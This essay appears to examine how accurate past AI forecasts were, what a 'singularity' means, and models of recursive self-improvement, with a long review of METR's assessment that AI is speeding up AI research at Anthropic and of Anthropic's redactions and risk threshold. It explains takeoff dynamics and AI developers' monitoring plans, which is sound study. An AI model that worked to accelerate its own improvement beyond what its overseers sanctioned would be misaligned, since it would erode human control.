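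Forecasters did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But while the survey was running, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that 24% was already above the median year-end forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, so the accuracy of the overall forecast depended heavily on a very recent result. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

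### Forecasts about mathematics

The largest errors were about the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The researchers' forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected even theorems good enough for a top journal to be 22 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

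Forecasts made much closer to the event were only slightly better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more. The median forecast among 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

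Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it correctly. He made his forecast in July 2025, 14 months before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem with no predictable solution date. They distinguished insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money. People can predict grind fairly well, but an insight may come next year or in fifty years. The recent record fits this distinction. Forecasts of revenue and time horizons were mostly wrong by months, while forecasts of famous proofs were wrong by decades. If human-level AI still needs a new insight, trends like METR's can't be used to predict when that insight will come.

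### Company leaders and AI 2027

By Todd's scoring, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found a much worse record for public predictions, with four out of five wrong. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. But five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones.

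One of its misses supports Todd's rule. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The prediction was therefore only slightly early for Amodei's company, although other companies may have been much further behind.

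The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough for its authors to grade. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion. Coding benchmark scores were well behind. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%.

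The grade depends heavily on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised it from about 65% to 75%, and taking the median raised it to 84%. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the authors' published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% when compared with a typical run of their model. Lifland and colleagues report that the authors raised the overall grade to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August as more data came in.

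In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate rests mainly on METR's report about Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the scenario implied.

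*AI 2027*'s authors graded their own forecast, but Todd also considers it one of the most accurate of the period. The scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later, so they should have expected progress at roughly this rate, somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace.

### Small economic effects

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. But many of them also expected AI to be much weaker than it is. Unless they would have predicted equally small effects from today's models, they were right partly because they underestimated how capable AI would become and overestimated how much AI of a given ability would change the economy, and these errors offset each other. A forecast of what AI can do is therefore a poor guide to when most people will notice it in their jobs or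 incomes.

### Whether to correct the dates or distrust them

Muehlhauser (2016), who was studying AI risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, asked whether patterns in past forecasts should change present ones. At the time, people often argued that the latest excitement about AI should be discounted because AI had been overhyped before. Applying that discount to researchers' forecasts about mathematics would have made them even less accurate.

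Moving dates earlier now seems reasonable for forecasts of AI's abilities that predate 2026, particularly those from surveys. But many of the recent misses have the same cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Forecasters who have already adjusted for that trend shouldn't adjust for it again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks some people changed their forecasts too much in November, partly because they hadn't changed them enough before.

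A more persistent error is overconfidence. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of. One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat by 2027. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found experts overconfident and thought models did better than expert judgement. Models can also produce overconfident forecasts, as the AI Futures Model did about November's speed-up.

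The record is therefore a better reason to widen the range of forecast dates than to move it earlier or later. Forecasts made a year ahead from a recent measurement have been fairly good, so the record doesn't justify ignoring dates altogether. A wider range makes both very early and very late dates more likely, so uncertainty alone is no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late.

Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 can soon be tested as well. Mowshowitz warns that if nothing dramatic happens that year, some people will treat it as proof that the forecasters were wrong about everything. Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome 40% and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by about 2.4 to 1. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by 12 to 1. But the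 AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that companies won't deliberately slow development. If they do, the year could pass without testing that forecast.

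## What a singularity is and the argument that one will follow

If a company's AI systems could do research as well as its staff, the company could run thousands of copies and set them all to work on better AI. Many people who expect such systems soon also expect a singularity to follow, but they use the word "singularity" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of the word

**An intelligence explosion.** In 1965 I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than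 the last, or the machines may have to wait for something that more intelligence can't speed up.

One kind of singularity is a limit on prediction. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a version of Vinge's 1993 essay, describes a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Vinge had noticed that science-fiction writers, who try to imagine the future for a living, increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it. This kind of singularity depends partly on how quickly people can understand what is happening.

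**An infinity point.** This was Solomonoff's term for the date at which a quantity in his equations would become infinite.

**Very fast economic growth.** The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) reports Hanson's suggestion that another such jump could make the economy double every month or even every week.

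Explosive economic growth, an infinity point and an intelligence explosion can occur separately. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year without reaching an infinity point, and enough copies of an AI no cleverer than people might cause such growth. An intelligence explosion could also begin inside one company before the wider economy changed much.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) takes Good's meaning as the core one and contrasts it with a loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable results, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The terms still vary, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the strict sense and use "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more people or computers.

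### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff derived his infinity point from two equations. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1.

yearly increase in c = R × x

yearly growth rate of x = A × c

R is the amount spent each year on AI computers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The second equation means that research makes computing cheaper, and that a community twice as large does so twice as fast. The computing power a dollar bought was doubling about every four years, so Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Together the equations give

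yearly increase in c = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The infinity comes from c². Once c is large, doubling the community makes it grow four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the community never grew, computing would keep getting cheaper at the old exponential rate.

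Solomonoff calculated that infinity would arrive after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long because the price of computing falls in the meantime.

The model assumes that a machine as capable as a human scientist already exists, that spending is steady, and that the machines never wear out. It also assumes that better designs become available immediately and that further improvements never get harder to find. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He expected only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers arriving in a single year, which is close to what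 Vinge meant by a singularity.

A curve of this shape, called a hyperbola, can fit well for a long time and then fail. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the human population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026), and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

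### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

Recent models usually allow for ideas getting harder to find. Many also hold the number of computers fixed, to see whether better software alone could keep the process going. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many AI systems, which write papers twice as fast. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes compared with the last.

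Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 80% | 3.4 years | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 2 times | 100% | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2.5 times | 125% | 8 years | 33 years | 343 years |

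If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential, and if each takes 125% as long as the one before, the growth rate keeps falling.

The usual way to express this is with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling then takes

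2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The three rows correspond to an r of about 1.5, 1 and 0.76. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to prevent an explosion. In the top row, each doubling takes 60% more research than the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it.

An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress, because the starting speed also matters. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

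*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds a condition that these models tend to obscure. Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. In the top row, the thirteenth doubling would have to take less than a month and the thirtieth about half a day. If building and testing a new system always took at least a month, growth could not reach infinity by any finite date, however large the improvements became. It could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last.

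Physical limits would end any such run. Signals take time to travel through a chip, and a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approached the best possible, r would fall below 1. The practical question is how far progress goes before that happens. Three doublings would make software eight times as good, and twenty would make it about a million times as good, though the same equation might describe the early part of both runs.

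### The argument in four premises

Chalmers breaks the argument into three steps. People will build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than anyone, and that AI will lead to systems as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. For AI research and its effects, it's useful to divide the argument a little differently:

1. AI will match human AI researchers.
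2. It will then speed up AI research.
3. The speed-up will sustain itself.
4. The result will transform the world outside the laboratory.

One of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This is a reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it will arrive. The rest of the argument for a singularity only requires AI to have an ability it can use to improve that same ability, not to match people at everything. Chalmers suggests programming as an example.

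The second premise is plausible if developers reach human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. Chalmers notes that human reproduction isn't such a method, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. A perfect copy of a human brain might not be easy to improve either. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can change the training method and can also run many copies of software that matches one researcher.

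For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed. AI could therefore aid research without starting an intelligence explosion.

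The fourth premise requires the abilities that improve AI to correlate with abilities that matter elsewhere. Chalmers points out that a system could become far better at programming without becoming better at science or at making peace. He thinks it might still be able to design other systems that are better at those things. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy.

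Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every step, so the premises are about what AI could do if nothing stopped it. Defeaters include disasters, but he thought the most likely one was that people or AI systems would choose not to continue. Hutter agreed that this was the most likely defeater, though he didn't think it very likely. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, which makes this possibility less hypothetical.

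### More speed and more intelligence

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gave six arguments for this doubt. Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near*, but he only leaned towards expecting a singularity.

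Walsh's best-known argument is that a dog that thought much faster still wouldn't play chess. He adapted it from Vinge, who had asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. This is a good objection to the view that faster chips alone will produce superintelligence. It's weaker against the four premises, which start with AI that can already do research. A competent scientist who worked a thousand times faster could do far more research, at least where experiments didn't cause delays. Vinge also allowed that someone might rewire the dog's mind before speeding it up. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly replies that AI might develop better ways of representing problems as well as think faster.

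Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, the inhabitants wouldn't notice any change. People outside would see the activity speed up until they could no longer follow it, and eventually it might look like random noise. Neither group would observe an intelligence explosion. If only the inhabitants sped up, they would have more time to think between events and would probably make better decisions, but there might be a limit to what anyone can work out from the same information.

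Intelligence might also have a ceiling. Perfect play at noughts and crosses can't be improved on, and AIXI has the highest possible score on Hutter and Legg's measure. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near the ceiling, but he shows that a score can become infinite just because of the scale chosen. Suppose a chess program's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we use 1/(1 − score) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score for perfect play becomes infinite, although the program is the same.

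Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by measuring software by its usefulness for research, counting any improvement as a doubling if it helps as much as running twice as many copies. Ord objects that models that track only efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. A system could become a million times more efficient at most of the work and still have to wait for people to do the rest.

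### Tipping points, complexity and limits

Walsh also sees no reason why progress should take off at the level of human intelligence. He is probably right about intelligence in general, but there is a natural threshold where research no longer needs people. Eth and Davidson give the example of AI that can do 95% of research tasks. People could then concentrate on the other 5%, which would get up to 20 times as much human effort as before. If AI could do 99%, the remaining tasks would get up to 100 times as much. The number of people limits the pace until AI can do every essential task, but that limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks.

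He also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns. He observed in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without improving its own algorithms. That distinction still matters, but Ord lists several cases in which AI has since contributed to AI research, including a more efficient way to multiply matrices and code for new AI systems.

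Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems get harder so quickly that even exponential growth in computing hardly helps. If each extra item doubles the work, for example, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items. Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of AI. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, he argued, AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI that built it.

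In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself and get a successor that was 100% as intelligent. More generally, he argues that complexity theory often describes how hard it is to solve the worst case or find an exact answer, when a good approximation would do. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also add up. By Branwen's calculation, a chess program that would win 94% of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

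Branwen's reply seems to show that complexity theory can't rule out powerful AI, and he adds that a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense doesn't require infinite intelligence. But his reply doesn't show that r is above 1, because designing better AI could still get harder faster than AI gets better at designing it.

Walsh argues that improvements in AI may bring diminishing returns. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, the total gain may never exceed a doubling. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large results, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing comparable. However, one great invention doesn't show that the next will be easier to find. Answering Walsh requires measuring how quickly AI research gets harder and how much AI helps with it.

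## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence on how much AI helps AI research comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase, but Anthropic didn't allow it to publish much of the evidence for this.

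### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could see information including test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, staff numbers, and computing used for training. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

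The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of method and models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. The early data may understate Anthropic's progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case their scores may be a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace.

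The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. Their internal scores don't fit the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

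AECI mostly covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and scores on such tasks can exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests. This gap between scores and usefulness would make progress look faster only if it had widened since October 2025, perhaps because companies trained more heavily on checkable tasks. However, METR also found that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

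### Causes other than AI

Anthropic uses more compute for training every year, as it did before October 2025, so training compute could explain why progress sped up only if it had started growing faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Training compute is only one input, however. A company can also hire more researchers, use more compute for experiments or buy better data, all of which could speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That is convincing for a single breakthrough but less so for hiring and experiments, which a company can keep increasing.

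A new way of training models can also change the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three measures, a separate trend for reasoning models best explained an earlier speed-up. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. The change coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computing used for each answer, which developers could have introduced without help from AI.

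METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

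### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing material. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

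McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR worries about. The roadmap argument has some force, since a description of what made research faster would help others speed up theirs. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them.

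The redactions are a bigger problem for the 80% estimate than for the 1.9 estimate. Readers can see how METR measured the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing it to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full version. For now, the 80% estimate is best treated as the judgement of well-informed outsiders, who disagreed among themselves about how fast Anthropic was progressing.

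These numbers matter to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by then, and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

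In an August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR reviewed public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position on whether it had met the threshold.

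### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

Cotra argues that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making each researcher much more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on things other than researchers' work.

Her argument starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose each grows threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace of progress would fit two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still grows only threefold, software efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three times its old rate of progress. If software had accounted for two thirds of the earlier progress instead of half, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

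Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and the computing they use to test ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

speed-up in software progress = √(speed-up in labour × increase in experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than usual, tripling the pace of software progress requires a ninefold speed-up in labour. The table applies the formula to several cases, assuming that software and training compute had contributed equally to progress.

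| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that labour had to speed up four- to ninefold at first, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and she suggests it may now be about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams have to divide up the work and coordinate.

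The answer is very sensitive to the weight the formula gives to labour. Tripling software progress would take slightly less than a fivefold speed-up if that weight were 70% instead of 50%, and about a 39-fold speed-up if it were 30%. The tenfold estimate is therefore less reliable than the general point that, if METR is right about the pace of progress and AI's share of it, AI must be making researchers considerably more than twice as productive.

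### Staff estimates and measured productivity

Anthropic's employees report a boost about as large as the one Cotra calculated. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But according to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

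METR (2026) had already made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Part of that difficulty is defining "productive." In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's work was with AI). Suppose a researcher uses AI to make 30 charts in a morning but would have made only the three most important ones by hand. Making all 30 by hand might have taken ten mornings, so the speed-up is tenfold, but the other 27 charts may add very little value. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI makes more valuable work practical.

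People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a 2025 experiment that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers had expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut the time by 20%.

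The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models probably speed programmers up, but that this kind of experiment has become unreliable. The people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to do tasks without it, so METR's later estimate of a 4% to 20% speed-up is probably too low. That estimate also concerns much weaker models than those Anthropic was using in October. The original experiment is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports, but it doesn't show that the true boost at Anthropic is small.

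Code output can be measured without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Even so, Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, if researchers produce eight times as much code, then coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. For example, if coding had a weight of one third in a formula like Cotra's, eight times as much code would exactly double the output. His argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. He adds that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics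 but no second person did.

*My picture of the present in AI*, which predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, gave a lower estimate. It put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Even if all research labour had sped up that much, the formula behind the table implies that overall progress would have been only about 13% faster. For both this estimate and the Slack polls to be right, the boost to overall progress must have grown more than sevenfold between April and October. The models improved a lot in that time, but the true figure for October seems more likely to be somewhere between the two.

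### Choosing which experiments to run

AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. Deciding what to observe next is the third grade of induction and a large part of what researchers call taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. The coding agent was the same for every model, so a model couldn't score well just by being a better programmer.

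Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as those attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the leading model that month was less than a third as efficient as the best human attempts.

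If this carried over to work inside an AI company, getting 2.3 times as much out of each experiment would have the same effect in Cotra's formula as having 2.3 times as much computing for experiments. That alone would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. It would also reduce the speed-up in labour needed to triple software progress from ninefold to about fourfold.

However, eight problems is a small sample, and a company's best researchers may do better than the recruited experts. The measure also includes only the computing used by experiments, not the computing the model uses to think. Most importantly, the designers had already chosen the problems. Choosing which problems to work on is also part of taste, and the evidence on that is less favourable to AI. When METR asked models to invent new tests of AI for its extended time-horizon measurements, its researchers found none of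 the tests useful.

### Other companies

No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's own figures show agents succeeding at more and longer research tasks during 2026, but they don't measure how much faster its models improved as a result. OpenAI's internal capability index has recently risen only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the best models across all companies, though the two indexes may not be strictly comparable.

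In October, Google reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. The difference from Anthropic could be real, since Anthropic may have better models for this work or use them more. It could also come from measurement, because Google was assessing itself and may have looked at different evidence. Either way, Anthropic's doubled pace isn't yet a good estimate for the whole industry, and METR's figure of 1.4, which includes every developer's models, is probably closer.

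## Whether the speed-up would sustain itself and reach the wider economy

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace might stay there or fall back. It can keep rising without more chips or staff only if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Whether the wider economy would then change as quickly is a separate question, with quite different evidence.

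### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research has grown. Karthik Tadepalli calculates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the work AI could do with a given amount of computing grew about 2.5-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled slightly more often than research staff, which gives an r of 1.07.

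Others have applied similar methods to different kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made estimates for language models and computer vision (software that recognises images) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Davidson and Houlden also studied computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs.

| Estimate by | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
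|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, ten doublings would take about three and a half years with an r of 1.89 and about twenty years with an r of 0.83.

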